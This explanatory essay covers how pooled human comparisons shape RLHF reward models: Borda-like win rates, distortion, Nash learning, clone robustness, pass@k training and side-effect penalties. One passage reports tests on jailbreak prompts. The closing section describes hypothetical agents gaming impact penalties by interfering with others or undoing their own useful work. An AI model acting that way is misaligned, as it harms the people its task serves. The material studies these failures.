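A chatbot's reward model usually learns from the comparisons of many annotators, who often disagree. Developers pool these comparisons and fit one score to each answer. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to a mixed population adds up each answer's win rates across annotators, meaning how often each person would choose it over the alternatives. The score is not the sum of the annotators' utilities, which is the total a group should use to rank its options under Harsanyi's theorem.

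Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 2 points of utility, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 20. Each annotator chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 2 = 6.8 points. But people in the majority choose A 88 per cent of the time and people in the minority almost never do, so A wins 0.6 × 0.8808 = 52.8 per cent of comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons therefore gives A a reward log(0.528/0.472) = 0.11 higher than B's.

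The result arises because the logistic curve flattens strong preferences. A lead of 2 already gives an 88 per cent chance, so a lead of 20 can add at most 12 points. If the minority preferred B by 200, A would still win 52.8 per cent of comparisons. But if every preference were a tenth as strong, with leads of 0.2 and 2, A would win only 37.8 per cent and B would get the higher reward. The curve is close to a straight line over that short range, so win rates roughly follow average utility. The more consistently annotators choose, the less their choices reveal about how strong their preferences are.

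A reward gap of 0.11 is small, but training can magnify it. The effect depends on β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the original model writes A and B equally often, the trained model writes A 52.8 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 91 per cent of the time when β is 0.05.

### Why rewards follow win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the same thing happens with any number of answers. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda score, the average rate at which an answer beats the others. Ranking by this score is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed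 in the eighteenth century.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let r(y) be the reward of answer y, and let σ be the logistic curve. Raising r(y) improves the fit as long as the model predicts too few wins for y, and worsens it once the model predicts too many. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates must therefore agree for every answer y:

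average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is the win rate of an answer with reward r(y) against all the answers, which rises with r(y). An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929 while working out how to rank players in tournaments.

The Borda score is still additive over people, because it is the average of each person's win rates. But a person's contribution now depends on which other answers are in the data. If a person always chooses the answer they like better, their contribution is the share of the other answers that they like less.

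*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the effect as a reweighting. If the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, and each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. On a single pair, that variance is 0.25 for someone who tosses a coin, 0.105 for someone who chooses A 88 per cent of the time and 0 for someone who is certain. As a person's preferences get stronger, their influence levels off but doesn't disappear, because their weight falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of those preferences. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences. In the example, the minority still pulls A's win rate down from 88 to 52.8 per cent.

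Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that win rates and average utility rank answers in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. This condition fails when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most customers slightly and seriously harms those who need the money.

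The theorem also assumes that each answer can have any reward, independently of the others, whereas a real network uses the same parameters to score all answers. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Luise Ge and colleagues that, when rewards are linear in fixed features of the answers, the fit can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. A real reward model can therefore depart from the Borda ranking as well as from average utility.

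### Different populations, identical data

Fitting the reward differently can't solve the problem in general. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no method can reliably recover average utility from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. The proof uses two populations and two answers, D and E. In the first population, everyone prefers E by 0.69 points. In the second, half the people prefer E by 6.91 points and the other half prefer D by 0.69. D wins a third of the comparisons in both populations, but E's average lead is 0.69 in the first and 3.11 in the second. The gap between these averages can grow without limit if E's supporters in the second population prefer it even more strongly, while the other half's preferences barely change. Because both populations produce the same comparison data, any method must return the same estimate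 for both, so it will be badly wrong about at least one.

The data may not even show which answer has the higher average utility. If everyone preferred A to B by 0.11 points, A would again win 52.8 per cent of comparisons, but this time it would also have the higher average.

These arguments assume that nobody knows which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population. How long annotators take to decide can also indicate how much they care. But very strong preferences are still hard to measure. Someone who prefers B by 10 points chooses A about once in 22,000 comparisons, so distinguishing a preference of 10 from one of 20 would take tens of thousands of repeated questions.

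### How much average utility a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a ratio called distortion. It is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy a method produces, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. Utilities need a fixed zero because distortion is a ratio, so here they run from 0 to R, in Bradley–Terry points.

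In the example, let each group's worse answer be worth 0, so R is 20. A then has an average utility of 1.2 and B has 8. The best policy therefore gets 6.7 times as much average utility as a method that always chooses A.

Gölz and colleagues compare standard training with Nash learning from human feedback, which sets up a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer, and the one whose answer an annotator prefers wins. Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every permitted opponent. With no limit on drift, this is the voting rule known as maximal lotteries. For large R, the bounds are roughly:

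| | Standard training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift | between R and R²/4 | R/2 |
| Limit on drift | can grow exponentially with R | R/2 |

The exact distortion of Nash learning is (R/2) · (1 + e^−R)/(1 − e^−R), which is 1.08 when R is 1 and 10 when R is 20. DPO has the same distortion as standard training in the paper's model.

No method can guarantee less than this figure if each annotator provides only one comparison. Suppose 91 per cent of people prefer A by 0.2 points and 9 per cent prefer B by 20. The two answers split the comparisons almost evenly, although B's average utility is about ten times A's. If B is among many answers like A, no method can identify it from the comparisons.

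The factor of 10 comes from the slope of the logistic curve. When two answers have nearly equal utility, each point of difference adds about 25 percentage points to the chance of winning, but the average over the full range of 20 points is only 2.5. A point of utility can therefore count ten times as much in one person's choices as in another's. This factor applies once to Nash learning, because its policy wins at least half the time against the best policy. It applies twice in the bound for standard training, because the Borda score compares each answer only with the pool of answers.

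Requiring a model to stay close to the original model makes standard training worse when most of the comparisons involve answers that the model can hardly ever write. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 10 and nearly everyone gives answer F a utility of 1, G a utility of 0 and H a utility of 10. One person in 5,000 instead gives G a utility of 10 and both F and H a utility of 0. Against H, F wins 2.2 comparisons in 10,000 and G wins 2.5. If nearly all the comparisons involve H, G gets a higher reward than F, although F's average utility is 500 times as high. If the original model almost never writes H, a model that must stay close to it then chooses G. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the compared answers come from the original model itself.

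Their results also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between chatbots' answers, and Sun and colleagues report that its data include more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. In the worst case, another model on the list could be about R times as useful on average as the top-ranked one.

### The case for counting win rates

Distortion describes the worst case, and adding a compromise answer shows how differently standard training can behave. Answer C is the second choice of both groups:

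| Answer | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 48.4% | −0.04 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 8.0 | 49.3% | −0.02 |
| C | 1 | 18 | 7.8 | 52.4% | 0.06 |

Standard training now favours C, whose average utility is almost as high as B's. Halpern and colleagues describe this as Borda's strength, because it favours answers most people find acceptable over those that please some and offend others. The usual criticism is that it favours bland answers.

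Win rates also limit how much influence any one person can have, because everyone's win rate lies between 0 and 1. In a sum of utilities, a person's influence grows with the size of their utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, so for some questions it may be better to give extreme preferences less weight.

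But adding C also reversed the order of A and B, even though A still wins 52.8 per cent of their direct comparisons. The reward depends on which answers are in the data, including near-copies of the same answer.

An answer can win a majority against every other answer and still not get the highest reward. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, the rest rank them Y, Z, X, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. X beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, but Y has an average win rate of 70 per cent, so Y gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that reward models inherit from Borda, and describes training losses that approximate other voting rules. Whether it is a failure depends on the aim, since 40 per cent of people rank X last and nobody ranks Y last.

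Annotators can also gain by exaggerating their preferences. If the majority in the example always chose A, instead of choosing it 73 per cent of the time against C and 88 per cent against B, A's average win rate would rise to 60 per cent and A would get the highest reward. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which uses the preferences of one annotator chosen at random. For the annotators described here, it would produce A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

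### Majority-vote labels

Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority choice. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote.

With only A and B, A then wins every comparison in the data. A 52.8 per cent majority looks the same as unanimity, and the gap between the rewards keeps growing until something else in training stops it. With all three answers, A beats B, B beats C with 51.4 per cent of the votes, and C beats A with 56.1 per cent. Each answer wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same reward and the compromise loses its advantage. Such a cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent.

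### What other rules would choose

This table shows each rule's choice with no limit on drift. The last four rows use the utilities listed above, which comparisons alone do not reveal.

| Rule | A and B only | A, B and C | Average utility with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | A | C | 7.8 |
| Majority-vote labels | A | tie | – |
| Nash learning | A | 13% A, 59% B, 28% C | 7.0 |
| Max-min | 91% A, 9% B | 89% A, 11% C | 1.9 |
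| Nash welfare | 60% A, 40% B | 20% A, 80% C | 6.5 |
| Average utility | B | B | 8.0 |
| A separate model for each group | A for the majority, B for the minority | the same | 9.2 |

Nash learning doesn't help with A and B, because A wins most comparisons. When preferences form a cycle, it mixes the answers so that no other policy beats the mixture on average. Its average utility here is lower than that of standard training. This is consistent with its better guarantee, which concerns only the worst-case population.

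*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) fits a separate reward model to each group of like-minded annotators, then trains the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. It finds the groups by alternately assigning annotators to reward models and refitting the models. In the example, the max-min policy mostly writes A, because the majority can never get more than 2 points and so is usually the worse-off group. The result also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each group's scores. If each group's rewards for A and B are centred on zero, the policy writes each answer half the time. *MPO* (2025) reports that training several reward models takes a lot of compute and that balancing them makes training unstable.

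Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so it gives priority to people who are worse off. Doubling one group's utilities doesn't affect the choice, but moving their zero point does. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rule can't be applied with only one comparison per person, because an even split could come from indifferent people or from two groups with strong opposing views.

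Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single reward model but have it predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and gives A the following chance of beating B:

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 52.8 per cent win rate fixes only the ratio at 0.07, so the gap between the means could be 0.07 with a spread of 1 or 0.7 with a spread of 10. The model has to learn the spread from how each answer fares against many others. A cautious developer can then score each answer by a low percentile of its distribution. If the distributions were correct, this would favour C, which is worth at least 1 to everyone, while A and B are each worth 0 to someone.

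In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mix of comparisons for helpfulness and comparisons for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. A distributional model that scored answers by the first percentile did so for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

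### Tests since 2025

Aouad and colleagues tested a smaller change to standard training. Their sign estimator fits rewards to put as many comparisons as possible in the right order, whatever the size of the gaps. If people's deviations from the average are symmetric, the majority always favours the answer with the higher average utility, so the estimator recovers the correct ranking. The deviations aren't symmetric in the example with A and B, so it also ranks A above B there.

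They simulated 200 people by prompting GPT-4o-mini with summaries of real people's survey answers, and collected each simulated person's preferences on 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The standard fit disagreed with average utility on about 12 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8 per cent. So average utility and win rates mostly agreed on these ordinary questions about helpfulness, although simulated people may differ from one another less than real ones do. They also tried the grouping step from *MaxMin-RLHF*. Using two groups improved on the standard fit, but using three or five worked less well than two, and the sign estimator did better than all of these.

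If every reply can have its own reward, the sign estimator amounts to the Kemeny–Young rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) tested that rule on language models that ranked one another's answers. The rule matched human rankings better and more consistently than the others tried, including Borda and Copeland. This is evidence about pooling judgements of quality, where there may be a right answer, but only weak evidence about conflicts between people who want different things.

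Serving different answers to different groups avoids some of these conflicts. If nobody belongs to more than one group, a developer can train a separate model for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) deals with overlapping groups, such as older users and coffee experts. Its algorithm keeps one distribution over answers for each group and mixes the distributions for a user who belongs to several. It needs only one comparison per person and gives every group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The total number of comparisons grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the drift limit allows the model to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

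Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate comparisons and to measure utility. They calculated distortion by comparing each group's average utility with what the best single distribution for that group would give, so lower distortion is better. The average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Nash learning raised average utility for the population but left the worst-off group with less than random choice did. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The corresponding distortions were 1.07 with their method, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice.

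The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, partly because the groups' tastes differed, so the benefit may be smaller for groups chosen another way. Both tests also used only a few fixed options, whereas a chatbot has to apply what it learns about a group to answers nobody has compared.

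## Counting near-identical answers more than once

Three annotators prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. Someone then adds B′, a slightly worse copy of B. The first three annotators now rank the answers A, B, B′, and the other two rank them B, B′, A. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, B now wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and B′ with 2, although no annotator has changed their preference between A and B.

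An answer gets one point each time an annotator prefers it to another answer, so five of B's seven points come from comparisons with its own copy. A reward model has the same flaw because it also ranks answers by their average win rate. Y won in the same way in the earlier example with X, Y and Z, but there one could defend it as a compromise. That defence fails for B, because A's supporters would rank it last if its copy were removed.

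Copies cause a problem when developers fit one score to people who disagree. If all annotators had the same utilities and chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, copies would do no harm, because with enough comparisons the fitted gap between A and B would be the true gap, whatever else was in the data.

Halpern and colleagues explain that near-copies are common in training data because a language model tends to answer a question in a few main ways. The same substantive answer therefore appears in many paraphrases, some longer or in a different order. The number of versions annotators see depends on how developers sample and filter answers, and has little to do with what people want.

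### Independence of clones

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed testing whether voting rules are independent of clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A rule passes if removing one clone never changes whether a given outsider wins or whether some clone wins.

B and B′ are clones, and removing B′ turns a win for B into a win for A, so the points system above, the Borda rule, fails the test. Instant-runoff voting passes. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, so B′ goes first and A then beats B by three votes to two. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examines candidates that are only nearly clones, because some voters rank another candidate between them. Instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs, another rule that passes with perfect clones, are generally not guaranteed to pass with near-clones. On real data they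 often passed anyway, especially when the two candidates were very close to being clones.

Maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind Nash learning, also choose A here, because A beats both B and B′ in a majority vote. Adding an exact copy of an answer never affects the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding an approximate copy can, however close it is. If B and B′ instead both beat every other answer, and 50.1 per cent of people prefer B′ to B, adding B′ moves the lottery from always choosing B to always choosing B′. This particular change is harmless for a chatbot, since the two answers are nearly the same.

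The problem also affects rankings of whole models. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out how easy it is to copy a model's answers, or even the model itself, and tweak the copy slightly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) warns that developers can crowd a leaderboard with closely related versions of one model. The paper's variant of maximal lotteries is unaffected by adding a model that is indistinguishable from an existing one or strictly worse.

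### How a copy changes the other scores

Procaccia and colleagues adapt Tideman's test to reward models, where every answer's score matters and not only the winner's. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one

- gives the two answers rewards that differ by at most δ
- changes the reward of every earlier answer by at most δ.

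The test applies when the win rates in the data match those in the population. In a small sample, more comparisons can add information even if they involve a copy.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit fails this test, even when the new answer is an exact copy. The proof uses three answers and three types of annotator. Their case study has the same pattern of preferences, with answers that describe Paris and focus on one topic each, so its topics can serve as labels:

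- 40 per cent of annotators rank romance first, art second and food third.
- 30 per cent rank food first, romance second and art third.
- 30 per cent rank art first, food second and romance third.

In the proof, neighbouring answers in a ranking differ by 2.3 points, so an annotator picks the better of them 91 per cent of the time. These are the average win rates against the other answers:

| Answer | Three answers | With a copy of food |
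|---|---|---|
| Romance | 54.5% | 51.4% |
| Art | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Food | 45.5% | 47.0% |

Food beats romance in 55 per cent of comparisons and loses to art in 64 per cent. Adding a second food answer therefore lowers romance's average and raises art's, which puts art in the lead. The copied answer still comes last, so a developer who only checked whether duplicates scored too highly would miss the problem.

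### Weighting answers by how unusual they are

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases need different treatment. Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted fit for them. It starts from an embedding, which turns each answer into a point in space so that similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Training then multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both answers.

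For example, in a square with sides of length 1, answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer at (0.9, 1), close to the third, lowers the first two weights only to 0.34 and 0.24. The new answer gets 0.395 and the third's weight falls to 0.025, so together they have 0.42, not much more than the third had alone.

The fitted rewards now follow weighted win rates, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight. If each Paris topic starts with a weight of one third, two identical food answers get one sixth each, and the weighted win rates do not change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones in general. When the answers are spread evenly over the space, the weighted fit gives the same rewards as the standard fit.

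The proof assumes that each annotator's utilities change only gradually with distance, so annotators choose almost at random between near-copies. The five annotators at the start violate this assumption because they all choose B over B′ every time. Under the standard fit, B overtakes A once annotators choose B over B′ more than 80 per cent of the time. Giving A half the weight and B and B′ a quarter each raises this threshold to 90 per cent, but B still wins because these annotators choose it over B′ every time.

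For the case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions of Paris and simulated the annotators, judging 1,000 pairs. A second set of 1,000 comparisons included a fourth topic, restaurants, that nearly duplicates food. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the first set and art the highest on the second. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same reward on both sets, even though each answer appeared in only one comparison and the theorem requires many comparisons of every pair. But the researchers designed the population and the prompts to show the effect. They acknowledge that ordinary descriptions of Paris may mix the topics, and that the case study doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

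The main drawback of the weighted fit is that someone has to decide which answers count as similar. Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible answers. An embedding may place "take 5 mg" very close to "take 50 mg", although one is safe and the other dangerous. The fit would then give both answers low weights as near-copies, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Penalties on an agent's side effects involve a similar choice if they count lost states of the world and many of those states are nearly identical.

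The weights also ignore how often the model writes each answer. A bizarre answer far from all the others gets a large weight, because a large region of the space is closer to it than to any other answer. The rewards then depend heavily on comparisons with that answer. The example from Gölz and colleagues, in which most comparisons involved an answer the model almost never writes, shows how misleading this can be. Procaccia and colleagues tried two definitions of the space, one restricted to the neighbourhood of the observed answers, and the weighted fit was robust to the added topic under both.

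### Showing a user several answers

Copies can also waste places in a model's output. Ordinary training values each answer separately by its expected reward, so if a model shows several answers and adds up their rewards, it does best to repeat the highest-scoring one. Suppose 60 per cent of users like only answer A, the other 40 per cent like only answer B, and each user sees two answers:

| Answers shown | Likes per user | Users who see an answer they like |
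|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1.2 | 60% |
| A and B | 1.0 | 100% |
| B and B | 0.8 | 40% |

If a user needs only one good answer, the value of a pair is the larger of its two likes, so a second copy of A adds nothing, just as the drone gains nothing by photographing the same squares again. The sum of likes favours two copies of A because it counts A twice.

A language model usually draws its answers independently, so it can't make sure that the second differs from the first. If it writes A with probability q, the share of users who find an answer they like among two draws is

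0.6 · (1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4 · (1 − q²).

Suppose 60 per cent of users want answer A, the other 40 per cent want answer B, and a user is satisfied if at least one of the answers drawn from the model is the one they want. Always writing A satisfies 60 per cent of users, however many answers are drawn. With two draws, the best model writes A 60 per cent of the time and satisfies 76 per cent. With five draws, the best model writes A 53 per cent of the time and satisfies 97 per cent.

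Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, compare a model that writes k answers with a rival that writes one. The model wins if a random user likes one of its answers at least as much as the rival's. They prove that for any population of users, some model wins with probability at least k/(k + 1) against every rival, which is 50 per cent with one answer, 67 with two, 80 with four and 90 with nine. No method can guarantee more in general. The k answers can be independent draws from an ordinary model, so developers don't need to train a model to write coordinated sets.

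The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, each of whom writes one answer and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy, so each player wins at most one time in k + 1. No player can gain by switching policies, so an answer from any other policy also beats k answers drawn from the equilibrium policy at most one time in k + 1.

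Nash learning gives the best guarantee for a single answer, but drawing more answers from the model may not improve that guarantee. If 51 per cent of users prefer A and the rest prefer B, a model trained with Nash learning always answers A. A rival that offers B then wins 49 per cent of the time, however many copies of A the model shows.

Even the standard formula for choices from a set counts copies separately. The chance that a user picks an answer is proportional to e^score, so if A and B have equal scores and the set contains two copies of A and one of B, the formula predicts that the user will pick a copy of A two thirds of the time. If the user values both copies identically, the true chance is one half. Economists call this the red bus, blue bus problem, because painting half the buses another colour shouldn't make people more likely to travel by bus. Cai and Zheng's guarantee holds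 whether copies are counted separately or as one answer.

Varied answers satisfy fewer users when each user reads only one. The model that writes A 60 per cent of the time satisfies 52 per cent of users with a single answer, while a model that always writes A satisfies 60 per cent. Cai and Zheng's guarantee for a policy tuned to four answers falls from 80 to 20 per cent when the policy writes only one. They assume that the user, or an automatic selector, always finds the best answer, but users may not want to read many answers, and selectors make mistakes. They haven't yet tested their method on language models.

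### Success in k attempts

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers, which removes most of the selection problem. A common score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Raising p has steeply diminishing returns. With eight attempts, an increase from 10 to 20 per cent raises pass@8 from 57 to 83 per cent, while an increase from 80 to 90 per cent adds almost nothing.

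On a single question, a model that is always right does best for any k. The objectives conflict when a change to the model helps on one question and hurts on another. Suppose a change raises p from 5 to 10 per cent on a hard question and lowers it from 90 to 80 per cent on an easy one. Average pass@8 rises from 67 to 78 per cent, but average pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, falls from 47.5 to 45 per cent. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this kind of conflict between questions to explain why training for pass@k can lower pass@1.

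*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) credits each sampled answer with how much it raises the best score in a group of k answers, averaged over every possible group of k in the batch. A batch of four answers with k = 2 has six pairs. If only one answer is right, it raises the best score in three of those pairs and gets a credit of 3/6. Each right answer gets 2/6 if two are right, 1/6 if three are right, and nothing if all four are right. Because the method uses only scores, it treats two right answers as duplicates even if they solve the problem in completely different ways.

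They trained two small open models for one attempt and for eight, and tested them on competition mathematics, coding problems and the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. The figures are percentages:

| Model and test | pass@1, trained for 1 | pass@1, trained for 8 | pass@16, trained for 1 | pass@16, trained for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.24 | 20.69 | 42.59 | 48.37 |
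| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.15 | 48.63 | 56.83 | 61.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.71 | 35.75 | 60.98 | 71.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.38 | 63.57 | 72.84 | 79.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.00 | 26.67 | 8.18 | 44.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.33 | 29.67 | 8.00 | 43.13 |

In mathematics and coding, training for eight attempts lowered pass@1 by up to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, while training for eight attempts greatly improved even the single-attempt score. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to better exploration, since the models found right answers to many more of the training puzzles. They also trained a model for eight attempts during the first 1,500 steps and for one attempt after that. This improved the score for every number of attempts above one without lowering pass@1.

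Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, found no loss in pass@1. They started from a model that had finished ordinary training and gave each group of k answers the score of its best member. By reusing answers in several groups, they got similar results with about a quarter of the computation. After a further round of ordinary training, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of logic puzzles. So the loss that Walder and Karkhanis measured is not inevitable, and it may depend on when the model is trained for several attempts.

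Scoring only the best attempt also removes any penalty for the others. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a reward that rises as a number approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. As k, the number of attempts, increases, the best policy centers its attempts closer to 1, and more of them overshoot. This does no harm if a checker discards the failures, but it can if every attempt takes effect, as when an agent sends eight emails and only one is excellent.

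### Whether a second copy is worth as much as the first

Philosophers disagree about whether a second identical good outcome adds as much value as the first. Nick Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, so duplicating a brain in pain doubles the pain. One of his reasons is that in an infinite universe every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere already, so if copies added nothing, nobody could make the world worse by causing pain. Thomas Hurka argued in *Value and Population Size* (1983) that an extra life adds more value to a small population than to a large one, whether or not the lives are alike. The two views are compatible, because Bostrom's is about how many experiences there are and Hurka's is about how much each further life is worth. Neither view gives a chatbot a reason to repeat itself,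 because an answer is valuable only for what the reader gets from it, and a second copy adds nothing for the reader.

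## Relative reachability, or counting lost states

A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may not think to mention the vase in its path. If the shortest route goes through the vase, a robot that maximises reward will break it. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would still have to foresee everything else the robot might damage. An impact penalty is meant to cover all such damage at once by reducing an agent's reward when it changes the world in ways its task did not require.

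Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure damage by the options that an agent destroys. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − λ · d(s, b).

Here s is the state after the agent's action, b is the baseline state that the penalty compares with s, and d measures how far s falls short of b. The penalty weight λ determines how much task reward makes up for a loss. A strict ban on irreversible actions would be too inflexible, because it would stop the agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for an omelette can outweigh the loss of the eggs, while the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the loss of a vase.

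### From reachability to a penalty

The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the average of γ^N under the best policy for reaching y, where N is the number of steps it takes. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, reachability is undiscounted and equals the chance of ever reaching y, which is either 1 or 0 when each action has only one possible outcome.

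The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability instead takes the average loss over all states:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state y. Gains in reachability don't make up for losses. With undiscounted reachability and certain outcomes, each lost state adds 1/|S| to the penalty, whatever it is like and however many others the agent has lost.

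Krakovna and colleagues treat this as one instance of a general value-difference form:

d(s, b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)).

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ(s) is the value of state s under x, wₓ is a weight, and f converts a difference in value into a penalty. For relative reachability, the sources of value are the states themselves, Vₓ is reachability, every weight is 1/|S|, and f penalizes only losses. Attainable utility preservation, another impact penalty, uses reward functions as the sources of value instead.

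### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, which works if only the agent changes the world. But suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can't reach any state that contains the sushi, so it loses points for something the customer did. It can avoid this penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

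The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the inaction world the vase is broken, so states with a broken vase are slightly closer there than in the world where the agent saved it. With discounting, the agent is penalized for this difference at every step, so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

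The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. Comparing only the current state with this baseline would miss delayed effects, since a vase that the agent has just dropped from a high building is still intact. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare what follows from each state if the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase.

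Even this can discourage an agent from preventing damage. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. In one version, wind will blow in and knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. By then an open door is the default, so the agent gets no credit for closing it. Similarly, a driving agent has no reason to stop at a red light, because once it has accelerated, carrying on is the default.

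Doing nothing may be dangerous. If a car's driving agent does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash, and spilled coffee incurs no penalty when compared with a crash.

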